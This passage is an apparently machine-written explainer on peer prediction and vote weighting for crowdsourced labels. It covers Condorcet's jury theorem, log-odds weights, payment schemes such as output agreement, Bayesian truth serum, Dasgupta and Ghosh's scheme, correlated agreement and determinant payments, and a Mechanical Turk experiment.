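# Peer prediction and delegated voting: getting reliable judgements from crowds of unknown quality

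## Combining answers when neither the truth nor the workers' accuracy is known

Peer prediction and delegated voting are methods for getting reliable judgements from a group when the correct answers are unavailable and nobody knows which members are competent. This problem arises constantly in data labelling. For example, after NASA's Magellan spacecraft mapped Venus by radar in the early 1990s, experts marked by eye what they took to be small volcanoes in the images, but nobody could go to Venus to check. In *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues (1994) treated the marks as noisy estimates of the truth and tried to work out how reliable and how biased each expert was.

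Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pay large numbers of strangers small sums for short tasks, create the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Efficient Crowdsourcing via Proxy Voting* (Cohensius, Ben Porat and colleagues, 2018) analysed two simple jobs of this kind. In one, 35 people judged whether each of 21 photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge. In the other, 41 people judged which picture in each of 25 pairs held more dots. The average participant got 4.7 of the photographs wrong (78% right) and 10.5 of the dot pairs wrong (58% right). The researchers could calculate this because they had the ground truth, meaning the correct answers. An organiser running a real job has only the workers' answers. A worker here is any person or language model that answers the questions.

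The organiser has to give workers a reason to look at the question and report what they see, because a worker paid a fixed sum per answer earns just as much by clicking at random. Even honest, diligent workers will disagree, so the organiser also has to decide whose answers to believe. A payment scheme that creates good incentives can leave this second problem unsolved, and a good way of combining answers does not by itself make anyone try harder.

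### Competence, gold questions and the one-coin model

A worker's competence, p, is the probability that the worker answers a question correctly, and the error rate is f = 1 − p. A weak worker is one with low competence. Blind guessing on a question with two options gives p = 1/2, so a worker with p below 1/2 does worse than chance.

The direct way to measure workers' competence is to mix in gold questions, whose answers the organiser already knows. Organisers mostly use them to throw out workers who fail. Cohensius and colleagues put one in each survey that they ran themselves, easy enough for anyone who had understood the instructions, and paid 30 cents to those who got it right. A check like that catches inattentive workers. Measuring skill takes many more questions, because a worker who is right 60% of the time still gets five in a row right about 8% of the time, while a worker who is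 right 90% of the time does so only 59% of the time. Someone also has to establish the gold answers first, which takes an expert's time and may not be possible.

Most of the theory uses the one-coin model, a special case of a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It treats each answer as a fresh toss of the worker's own coin, which lands on "correct" with probability p. If a question has more than two options, the worker's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) states the model's two assumptions. A worker's p stays the same over time and across questions, and once the true answer is fixed, one worker's mistakes carry no information about another's.

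Neither assumption is safe. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (2023) extends the model to a mixture of easy and hard questions, because the same worker may be excellent on one kind and close to guessing on the other. A single average p then underestimates that worker's accuracy on the easy questions and overestimates it on the hard ones. It does more damage when workers' errors are not independent, as the arithmetic of voting shows.

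### What a plain majority can do

The simplest rule is to give every worker one vote and take the majority answer. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed when this works. If a question has two options, and voters err independently and each have the same probability p above 1/2 of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the example of 13 voters with p = 0.8, whose majority is right more than 99% of the time. If p is below 1/2, the probability that the majority is right instead falls towards 0 as the group grows.

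The large-group result holds even when workers differ in competence, as long as their average competence stays above 1/2 by some fixed margin. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) gives a bound that shows how fast the error falls as the group grows. If n independent workers all answer and their average competence is m, the majority errs with probability at most exp(−2n(m − 1/2)²). For an average of 0.6, this bound is 13.5% with 100 workers and about one in 22,000 with 500.

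A small group can have an average competence above 1/2 and still be wrong more often than right. Grofman and colleagues describe a trio with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28. The average is 0.52, yet the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two weak members outvote the perfect one whenever both are wrong. Adding members can also make the majority less accurate when the newcomers are much weaker than the existing members. An average above 1/2 is therefore a useful guarantee for large crowds, but little guide to how a panel of five will perform.

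The condition on errors is harder to meet. Even if workers never see each other's answers, their errors may not be independent, because the same causes can affect them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. The experts looking at Venus all looked at the same blurred pixels, and repeated runs of one language model share nearly everything. When a common cause misleads most of the crowd on a question, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. An enormous crowd therefore can't be right more often than the common evidence points the right way. If that evidence misleads most voters on one question in ten, the crowd's accuracy will level off at about 90% however many voters are added.

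### The best weights when competence is known

Counting a guesser and an expert equally wastes what the expert knows. Suppose that the organiser does know each worker's p, that the two options are equally likely beforehand, and that errors are independent. A worker at 0.9 who answers "yes" is nine times as likely to say so when "yes" is true as when it is false. Her answer therefore multiplies the odds on "yes" by 9, which is p/(1 − p). A second, independent worker multiplies the odds again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the rule becomes a weighted vote in which each worker's answer counts for

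weight = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The option with the larger total is more probable, so no other rule can be right more often under these assumptions. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich give a modern statement and proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013).

A worker with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and a worker with accuracy 0.6 gets 0.41. Five workers at 0.6 who all say "no" have a combined weight of 2.03, so a single worker at 0.9 who says "yes" outweighs them. The odds on "yes" are only 9 to 7.6, or a probability of 54%, and a sixth worker at 0.6 saying "no" would reverse the result. But five such workers are unanimous on fewer than one question in ten. Over many questions, letting the strong worker decide gives 90% accuracy, while a plain majority of the six, with a coin toss for ties, gives 77%.

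Weak workers still earn their keep once the strong ones can disagree. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, take a group with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6:

| Rule | Probability that the group is right |
|---|---|
| One of the best members decides | 0.900 |
| Plain majority | 0.877 |
| Weighted vote | 0.927 |

Under the weighted vote, the two strong members decide the outcome when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they disagree. A worker's weight depends only on that worker's competence, so the organiser does not have to recalculate it when others join or leave. A worker with a competence of 0.5 is guessing and gets a weight of zero. A worker at 0.1 gets −2.20, so each of their answers counts as a vote for the opposite option and is as informative as an answer from a worker at 0.9.

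All of this assumes that the workers answer independently. If the five workers at 0.6 are copying one of the five, they count as one voter at 0.6, and their joint weight is 0.41 instead of 2.03. For groups that vote together, Shapley and Grofman recommend finding the competence of the bloc and weighting it as one person.

*Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) gives an example of how trusting the model too far can mislead an organiser. Suppose 210 workers, each with an accuracy of 0.8, split 110 to 100 on a question. Each surplus vote multiplies the odds by 4, so with a surplus of ten the formula gives odds of about a million to one in favour of the larger side. But if the model held, about 168 workers would answer correctly, give or take six, and a near-even split would be all but impossible. The sensible conclusion is that something about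 the question divided the crowd.

The organiser seldom knows p, but can estimate it from a worker's score on gold questions or on past questions whose answers are now known. With few such questions, the formula can give extreme weights. For example, a worker who gets five out of five has an estimated p of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a different weight, the estimated p minus 1/2. This weight is always finite, but it cannot give one outstanding worker as much influence as their accuracy warrants.

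### Why agreement cannot settle who is right

An organiser with no gold questions can still compare workers' answers to see who agrees with whom. Workers who look carefully at the same picture should often give the same answer, so perhaps those who agree most are the most reliable. On two-option questions, this inference needs an assumption that cannot be justified from the answers alone.

Reversing every true answer and replacing each worker's competence p with 1 − p does not change the probability of any pattern of answers. For example, a worker with competence 0.9 says "yes" with probability 0.9 when the true answer is "yes". If the true answer is instead "no" and her competence is 0.1, she is wrong with probability 0.9, so she still says "yes" with probability 0.9. The same holds for each worker on each question, and because the workers err independently, it also holds for their combined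 answers. Collecting more answers therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

Agreement rates show the symmetry. Two workers with competences p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Replacing p by 1 − p and q by 1 − q swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged. Three workers with competences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore agree pair by pair on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, and so do three workers with competences 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Yet the majority answer is right 90% of the time in the first group and 10% of the time in the second.

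Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that if at least three workers are not merely guessing, enough answers reveal how far each worker's accuracy p is from 1/2 and which workers fall on the same side of 1/2. The answers don't reveal which side that is. Two workers are too few to learn even this much, because an agreement rate of 68% fits two workers with accuracy 0.8 as well as a perfect worker paired with one at 0.68. Agreement rates also can't identify a single expert in a crowd of guessers, since every pair of workers agrees half the time.

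Breaking the tie requires an assumption that the answers themselves can't supply. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list the usual ones: every worker's accuracy is at least 1/2, or the average is, or one particular worker's is. The second is the mildest assumption about the crowd as a whole, and it also supports Condorcet's theorem. But it can require many questions when the average is only just above 1/2. Bonald and Combes construct a crowd in which two pairs of workers contradict each other and everyone else is only slightly more accurate than chance. Only the others' small edge over chance shows which pair to believe, and halving that edge quadruples the minimum number of questions in Bonald and Combes's bound.

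Alternatively, the organiser can rule out the mirror world with a little outside information about the truth, such as a few gold questions or a known base rate. An organiser who knows that one photograph in ten shows the bridge can reject the mirror world in which nine in ten do. With three or more options, the mirror is no longer exact in the one-coin model, because errors scatter over several wrong answers. The difficulty returns when most of the crowd finds the same wrong answer tempting.

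Several kinds of scheme rely on workers to check one another, and each has to make an assumption of this sort. Peer prediction pays or scores workers by comparing their reports with those of other workers. *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2019) proposes proximity weighting, which gives more weight to workers whose answers are closer on average to everyone else's. In leader-and-follower schemes, a few leaders answer every question and many followers answer a handful each. Each follower's answers determine which leader gets that follower's weight. Delegated voting lets voters choose who will vote for them, and under liquid democracy the chosen delegate may pass those votes on to someone else. Endorsement schemes set weights from workers' explicit statements that other workers are trustworthy or competent.

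## Paying workers by comparing their answers

An organiser without an answer key can still pay workers by results, by checking each worker's report against another's. The simplest scheme, output agreement, gives two workers the same question and pays both when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used this rule in their ESP game (2004), in which two strangers saw the same image, typed words to describe it, and scored when they typed the same word.

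Suppose two workers answer questions for which "yes" and "no" are each correct half the time, and each worker is right 80% of the time. If both report what they see, they match on 68% of questions, so at a dollar a match, careful work earns an average of 68 cents a question. If both say "yes" to everything without looking, they always match and earn a dollar a question. Neither can earn more by changing strategy alone, because a "no" would break a match, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is an uninformative equilibrium because the reports don't depend on the questions. Under output agreement, an uninformative equilibrium pays best and takes no effort.

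Even workers who aren't trying to collude have a reason to misreport. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005), which gave peer prediction its name, uses the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience with this seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If her pay depends on matching the next buyer's report, she will not report the bad experience.

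### Scoring the forecast that a report implies

Miller and colleagues also compare each worker with a peer, but they change what the organiser compares. Their example is a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. After a bad experience, a buyer should lower the probability that the product is good from 50% to 21%. The chance that the next buyer has a good experience is then 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45, or about 54%. After a good experience, that chance is 71%. Even a buyer who had a bad experience should therefore expect the next buyer to have a good one, so under output agreement she would report "good".

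In the peer-prediction method, the organiser does this calculation for the worker. He uses her report to forecast a peer's report, then scores that forecast against what the peer actually reports. He uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who states her true probabilities. One such rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

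If the unhappy buyer reports "bad", the organiser enters a forecast of 54% good and 46% bad, which matches her own belief. Her average score is 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69. If she reports "good", he enters 71% and 29%, and her average score falls to −0.75. A buyer with a good experience also does better by reporting it, averaging −0.60 rather than −0.66. The buyers don't have to calculate anything and only have to trust that the organiser has the right figures and that their peers will be honest.

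The scores are negative, but the organiser can add a constant so that everyone gains by taking part, and multiply all the scores by enough to make forming an opinion worth the effort. The multiplier can be large. In this example, a buyer who never tries the product and always reports "good" averages −0.656, while an honest buyer averages −0.632. To make a cent's worth of effort worthwhile, the organiser has to pay more than 41 cents per point, and payments then vary by about 37 cents depending on what the peer says. Scoring each worker against several peers and paying the average reduces this variation.

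The method makes the demanding assumption that the organiser and all the workers share the same prior beliefs about how common good products are and how often each kind of product produces a good experience. Knowing how often each kind does so is close to knowing the workers' competence in advance. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings, for instance by sorting earlier products by their share of good ratings. That works only if the earlier raters were honest. A worker with private information also has a motive to misreport. If she has reason to think that this seller's standards have slipped, she may prefer a false report that brings the organiser's forecast closer to her own. Miller and colleagues would let her state such beliefs separately, ideally before she tries the product.

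The scheme also has uninformative equilibria. If every buyer reports "good" regardless of experience, each forecast gives "good" a probability of 71%, the peer reports "good", and everyone scores ln 0.71 = −0.34. Honest buyers average −0.63. A buyer who reported "bad" in this crowd would score −0.62, so no buyer gains by switching. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that every scheme that collects only two workers' answers to one two-option question has this problem: if honesty is an equilibrium, some uninformative equilibrium pays more. With many workers per question, a designer can avoid this, but *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that the known way of doing so still requires full knowledge of the prior.

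### Asking for a prediction too

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, spares the organiser from having to know the prior. Each worker gives an answer and also predicts what fraction of the other workers will choose each option. Let x_k be the fraction who actually choose option k, and y_k the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. A worker who answers k and predicts the fractions z₁, z₂ and so on scores

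ln(x_k / y_k) + a × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(zⱼ / xⱼ).

The first term, the information score, is positive when the worker's answer is more common than the crowd predicted. The second term, weighted by the positive constant a, penalizes a poor prediction. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. With a = 1, the scores of the whole crowd sum to zero, so workers cannot gain as a group by colluding.

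The information score rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do. Suppose a large crowd tries the product from Miller and colleagues' example. A worker with a bad experience expects 46% of the others to have had one too, while the happy workers expect only 29%. She therefore thinks most of the crowd underestimates how common her answer is. If the product is bad, 55% will report "bad" against an average prediction of about 37%, and reporting "bad" scores +0.38. If the product is good, only 15% will report "bad" against a prediction of 31%, and reporting "bad" scores −0.73. She puts the chance of a bad product at 79%, so she expects to score +0.15 by reporting "bad" and −0.19 by reporting "good". The "surprisingly popular" rule for choosing an answer also compares actual with predicted popularity, and the next section covers it alongside the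 experiments.

Under the Bayesian truth serum, workers still need a common prior, although the organiser no longer has to know it, and the proof needs a very large crowd. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that a labelling job has only a few workers on each question because every extra answer costs money. A later version, the robust Bayesian truth serum, works with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that blind agreement earns the highest possible payment under it. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that organisers will want to collect predictions, because the forms are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

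### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

A labelling job usually consists of many similar questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh use them to estimate how often two workers would agree without looking at the questions. Their scheme needs only two workers and three questions. One worker answers A and B, the other answers B and C, and neither knows which question they share. Both receive 1 if their answers to B match, and both lose 1 if the first worker's answer to A matches the second worker's answer to C. Since A and C are different questions, a match between those answers can only reflect how often the two workers say "yes" in general. With more questions, the organiser can instead subtract the rate of agreement expected from how often each worker says "yes" overall.

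The two workers at 0.8 still agree on 68% of shared questions when they report honestly. On unshared questions, where each says "yes" half the time, they agree on 50%. Their average pay is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per question. If both always say "yes", they agree on every question, shared or unshared, and earn 1 − 1 = 0. A worker who tosses a coin also earns 0, whatever the other does.

The calculation is the same for any two competences p and q. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, each worker says "yes" half the time whatever their competence, so the amount to subtract is always 1/2:

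pay = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − 1/2 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2.

A worker whose peer has accuracy 0.8 increases her pay from 0.18 to 0.24 by raising her own accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9. If a fraction b of the questions have "yes" as the true answer, the pay becomes 2b(1 − b)(2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is largest when b is one half. For two workers with accuracy 0.8, it falls to 0.065 when one answer in ten is "yes", and to 0.007 when one in a hundred is. An organiser looking for abusive posts that make up one in a hundred would have to multiply the payments by about 25 to create the same incentive as on balanced questions.

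The factor (2q − 1) makes every worker's incentive depend on the peer's competence. Against a peer at 0.6, the worker at 0.8 earns only 0.06 per question by being honest. Against a peer at 0.3, she loses 0.12 by being honest, whereas she would earn 0 by tossing a coin and gain 0.12 by reporting the opposite of what she sees. If she does not know which peer she will face, whether honesty pays depends on the average competence of the possible peers, because the pay is linear in q. An expert among workers who are mostly misled therefore has a reason to give the wrong answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that nobody does worse than chance. They suggest screening workers beforehand to ensure this, so the scheme may still need some gold questions.

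Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that when all workers beat chance, full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, even if workers differ in competence and can treat each question differently. The organiser must assign peers so that workers can't tell which questions their peers will answer poorly, because they would shirk on those questions. No other equilibrium pays more. There is one that pays the same, in which everybody looks carefully and then reports the opposite, but workers would have to coordinate to reach it.

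It is still an equilibrium for everyone to guess, though guessing now pays nothing. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Waggoner and Chen that schemes of this kind always have an uninformative equilibrium, so a designer who relies on self-interested workers alone can only make it unattractive. Dasgupta and Ghosh remove it by adding trusted workers who always report honestly, such as teaching assistants in a class where students grade one another. As long as each worker has some chance of being compared with a trusted peer, effort earns more than guessing if the payments are large enough, but they may have to be very large. If a worker who is right 80% of the time has a 1% chance of facing a trusted peer who is right 90% of the time, and everyone else guesses, honest work earns her an average of 0.0024 points per question, so covering one cent of effort would take more than four dollars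 per point.

The peer truth serum is a related scheme that divides where Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtracts. Workers earn something only when their answers match, and a match pays in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. In the product example, a match on "good" pays 1/0.65 and a match on "bad" pays 1/0.35. The unhappy buyer expects 0.46/0.35 = 1.33 from an honest report and 0.54/0.65 = 0.82 from a false one. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the scheme as a generalisation of output agreement with a weaker assumption. Output agreement requires each worker's own answer to be the one a peer is most likely to give. The peer truth serum requires only that a peer is more likely to say "bad" when the worker has seen "bad" than when the worker has seen anything else. But the organiser has to estimate how common each answer is from a large set of reports. If he fixes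 the frequencies in advance, workers who all say "bad" earn 1/0.35 = 2.86 each time.

### More than two answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof covers questions with two options. With more options, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and workers can earn more by reporting similar options as one. Shnayder and colleagues describe labellers whose options include "ape" and "monkey". Suppose that half the photographs show leopards, a quarter apes and a quarter monkeys. Two workers always recognise a leopard, but each tells apes from monkeys correctly only 80% of the time. If they answer honestly, they agree on 84% of shared questions and 37.5% of unshared ones, and earn 0.465. If both call every ape or monkey an "ape", the organiser loses a distinction it wanted, but they agree on all the shared questions and half the unshared ones, and earn 0.50.

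Subtracting chance agreement works for questions with several options if each answer a worker gives makes every different answer from the peer less likely than usual. Shnayder and colleagues call such questions categorical, and tested how common they are using 325,523 assessments by students of one another's work on a large online learning platform. The data covered 104 grading questions. About a third of those with three possible grades were categorical, and none of those with four or five were. A grade of 2 makes a peer's 3 more likely, so graders could gain by reporting neighbouring grades as the same grade.

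Their own scheme, correlated agreement, treats related answers as matches. For every pair of answers i and j, the organiser considers

Δ(i, j) = P(one worker says i and the other says j) − P(i) × P(j),

which is positive when the two answers occur together on the same question more often than chance would produce. The payment follows Dasgupta and Ghosh's recipe, a score on the shared question minus a score on unshared ones, but any pair of answers with a positive Δ scores 1 and every other pair scores 0. In the example, Δ is 0.1075 for ape with ape, 0.0175 for ape with monkey and −0.125 for ape with leopard. "Ape" and "monkey" therefore count as a match, and honest workers earn 0.50. They gain nothing by merging the two labels, because the payment rule has already merged them.

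Shnayder and colleagues call correlated agreement "informed truthful", meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any combination in which a worker ignores the questions pays strictly less. Average pay is the sum of the Δ values of the pairs of observations that score 1. Honest workers score 1 on exactly the pairs with positive Δ, and no other set of pairs has a larger sum. If a worker always gives the same answer, the pairs that score 1 make up whole columns of the Δ table. Each column sums to zero, so average pay is zero.

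The scheme needs no more questions than Dasgupta and Ghosh's, three for a pair of workers, but the organiser must know which answers tend to occur together. An organiser who doesn't know this can estimate it from the reports. To stop workers from influencing their own scoring rule, he splits the questions in half and uses the pattern in one half to score the other. Honesty is then optimal only to within a small error. Shnayder and colleagues' bound on the number of questions grows with the cube of the number of options, so it is about sixteen times as large for five options as for two. Halving the permitted error quadruples it.

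A worker who doesn't try to tell apes from monkeys earns exactly as much as one who does. The guarantee covers whether workers look, but not how closely. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition that rules out this weakness. If no two rows and no two columns of the table of signs are identical, honesty pays strictly more than any other strategy when the peer is honest. In the example, the rows for "ape" and "monkey" are identical. In Shnayder and colleagues' grading data, about half of the 104 questions had no identical rows or columns.

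Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some patterns of answers, no payment of this form can make honesty strictly best, even if the organiser knows every value of Δ and may attach any score to any pair of answers. The ape and monkey example has the structure used in their proof. If the two matching pairs, ape–ape and monkey–monkey, carry a higher total score than the two mixed pairs, at least one of two joint strategies pays more than honesty: both workers say "ape" for every primate, or both say "monkey". If they do not, one worker can swap the two names throughout without loss.

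### Paying by determinant

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) gets around this limit by scoring whole batches of questions together. For two workers and yes-or-no questions, the organiser divides the questions into two batches. For each batch, the organiser counts how often both workers said "yes" (YY), both said "no" (NN), only the first said "yes" (YN), and only the second said "yes" (NY). The organiser then calculates the determinant of each batch's table of counts, YY × NN − YN × NY, and pays the product of the two determinants. With C options, each table has C rows and C columns, and the procedure is otherwise the same.

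The determinant is zero on average if the two workers' answers are unrelated. It also shrinks when a worker garbles what she sees, because garbling multiplies it by a number between −1 and 1. Only a consistent relabelling of the answers, such as swapping "yes" and "no" throughout, leaves its size unchanged. Kong calls the absolute determinant of the table of joint probabilities "determinant mutual information". Because the batches are independent, the product of their determinants is, on average, proportional to the square of this measure.

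The labelling example shows the effect on workers who might ignore the difference between apes and monkeys. The payments in the last column are on a different scale from the others, so comparisons are meaningful only within a column.

| What the two workers do | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Correlated agreement | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.465 | 0.50 | 0.00013 |
| One calls every primate an "ape" | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0 |
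| Both call every primate an "ape" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say "leopard" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kong proves that honest reporting maximises a worker's average pay whatever the other workers do. Honesty pays strictly more than any other strategy except relabelling the answers, provided at least one peer with informative answers is honest. No joint strategy pays more than everyone being honest. The organiser needs no prior, and two workers are enough if each answers at least twice as many questions as there are answer options, so four for yes-or-no questions and ten for a five-point scale. Kong assumes that each worker follows the same strategy on every question. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme and correlated agreement don't need that assumption, because their payments are linear in the frequencies of the answers.

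Squaring also solves the problem of a peer who is worse than chance. For two options, the average payment is proportional to the square of (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so a peer with accuracy 0.3 gives the same incentive as a peer with accuracy 0.7. In one of Kong's illustrations, two workers who mostly contradict each other produce determinants of −6 and −4 and are paid the product, 24. Kong shows that if workers err independently and at least three of them are informative, average scores rank workers by the quality of their answers without any ground truth. However, the organiser cannot tell a worker who is usually right from one who is usually wrong, so workers with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 tie in this ranking.

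Using only a few questions also makes the payment erratic. With four balanced questions, two honest workers with 0.8 accuracy receive a nonzero payment in only about 8% of cases, and the average payment is 0.032 points. To cover one cent of effort per question, the organiser would have to pay more than $1.23 per point, against about six cents under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. A worker would usually earn nothing and occasionally gain or lose that amount. Longer batches make the payment steadier.

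Nearly all the guarantees concern a worker's average pay, which people who dislike risk may not try to maximise. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that a worker's score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* pursues a stronger guarantee, under which honesty gives a worker at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. This guarantee requires fairly simple scores, so the paper concentrates on schemes based on agreement between workers' answers.

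### Workers of unequal skill

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, both members of a pair earn the same on average, even if one is much more competent. Workers with competences of 0.9 and 0.6 each earn 0.08 per question when matched with each other. Their pay differs when the organiser averages it over many peers. If the crowd's average competence is 0.7, the stronger worker earns 0.16 per question and the weaker one 0.04. If the average is 0.55, they earn 0.04 and 0.01, and the organiser needs far more questions to tell them apart.

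The organiser may also want the payments to sum to zero, so that workers fund each other's rewards and he pays nothing. Miller and colleagues show how to arrange this by charging each worker for the score of someone whose result she cannot influence. A worker who knows that her judgement is less precise than other people's then expects to lose money, and would rather not take part. This could usefully filter out less precise workers, but it could also leave too few. The organiser can take deposits in advance to stop workers from leaving without paying after a bad result.

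Workers can differ in their standards and tastes as well as in their accuracy. Some graders are harsh and others lenient, and a fan of action films may rate highly the films that a fan of romantic comedies rates poorly. When the organiser can identify these types of worker, Miller and colleagues propose that he use the worker's type to interpret her report and the peer's type to predict the peer's report. A low mark from a lenient grader is then stronger evidence that the work is poor than the same mark from a harsh one.

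A single table of correlations can be misleading in schemes that use many questions. If action fans agree with one another and disagree with comedy fans, the two effects may cancel out across a mixed crowd, leaving no agreement to reward. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal, Parkes and Shah, 2017) extends correlated agreement by grouping workers according to how they answer and learning which answers go together for each pair of groups. The guarantee still holds approximately. Kong's determinant payment handles opposite tastes without grouping, because it pays as much for consistent disagreement as for consistent agreement.

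### Agreeing on a cheap signal

All these guarantees compare honesty only with other ways of using the same observation, so they do not cover workers who look at something else. Workers might report a feature they can see at a glance, such as whether a photograph is bright or an essay is long. Gao and colleagues raised this objection in 2016 and called such features cheap signals. Kong gives the example of workers who agree to answer with the first letter of the question, without reading it.

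Workers can earn much more by reporting an easily observed feature than by making the judgement the organiser wants. Suppose that half the photographs are bright, and that two workers answer "yes" to the bright ones and "no" to the rest. They agree on every shared question and on half of the unshared ones, so they earn 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, compared with 0.18 for two honest workers with accuracy 0.8. Correlated agreement pays the same amounts on yes-or-no questions. The determinant payment widens the gap through squaring, so the workers who use brightness earn nearly eight times as much as the honest pair.

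Workers can end up there without conspiring. Suppose brightness predicts the true answer 70% of the time and honest workers' mistakes are unrelated to brightness. A worker who uses the shortcut while everyone else is honest earns 0.12 instead of 0.18, which may be worth it if looking properly is tiring. Each worker who takes the shortcut makes it more profitable for the next. Once about 14% of the crowd use it, it pays more than honesty even for someone who finds the work effortless. Runs of the same language model might settle on such a feature without communicating, since they share their training and may share a prompt.

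Miller and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a worker knows something about her peers' opinions. An economist on a mixed review panel may know roughly how the computer scientists will react to a proposal. If her score depends on forecasting their reports, she has a reason to shift her own towards their opinion. Miller and colleagues suggest asking about each dimension separately, such as the proposal's merit as economics and its merit as computer science, so that she has no unreported knowledge that would help to predict the next report. An organiser can do this only for features he has thought of. Kong and Schoenebeck take another approach, which assumes that more sophisticated workers know what less sophisticated ones believe.

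Gao and colleagues propose checking a random fraction of the answers against ground truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed plain spot checks as very wasteful at the scale needed to create the right incentives. In the example of the brightness shortcut, checking works better alone than as a small supplement to peer payments. If everyone else goes by brightness, an honest worker earns 0.12 in peer payments instead of the 0.50 she would get by doing the same. Suppose the organiser checks one question in ten and pays a bonus for each correct answer among those checked. Honesty raises her accuracy on those questions only from 70% to 80%, so the bonus would have to exceed 38 times the payment for a match for her to prefer looking properly. Without the peer payments, her expected gain from the bonus would only have to cover her effort.

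## Tests of peer prediction with people and language models

Even if honest reporting is an equilibrium, real workers may settle on a different one. A careful worker can also score lower on a job than a careless one, and an answer that earns a high payment can still be wrong.

### Whether people report honestly

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), ran the first controlled experiment on how people behave under a peer-prediction scheme. They recruited nearly 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk and gave them a Halloween story in which a group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the candies in one type and 70% in the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays each child based on their own claim and the others'. Players could not talk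 to each other, but they saw a summary of the claims from earlier rounds. Most games lasted 20 rounds, and each player received a dollar plus their average reward per round.

In the first version, three players took part and the clown compared each claim with that of one other player, chosen at random:

| | The other player claims M&M's | The other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
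| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player holding an M&M expects 92 cents for saying so and 67 cents for lying. A player holding a gummy bear expects 90 cents for the truth and 57 for a lie. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which each player expects 91 cents a round. But if everyone claims M&M's whatever they hold, everyone earns $1.50.

Many players found this out, and the share of games in which all three always claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. At most 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Gao and colleagues then paid $1.50 for any match and 10 cents for any mismatch, hoping that players would find it harder to coordinate if neither candy paid more. But 36% of games still settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

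An organiser can make unanimous claims unattractive when there are four players and each player's pay depends on the claims of all three others. Gao and colleagues tried two such payment rules. Under the first, unanimity was no longer an equilibrium. Under the second, it paid 15 cents, while honesty paid 50 cents. Hardly any of these games ended in unanimous claims, but none ended with everyone honest. Under the first rule, more than half the players behaved almost as if they were tossing a coin.

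In a comparison group, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 15% to 20% of players under three of the four peer-payment rules. The flat-pay players also could not see anyone else's claims, so payment was not the only difference. Still, the result does not support the hope that people will choose honesty simply because it is an equilibrium.

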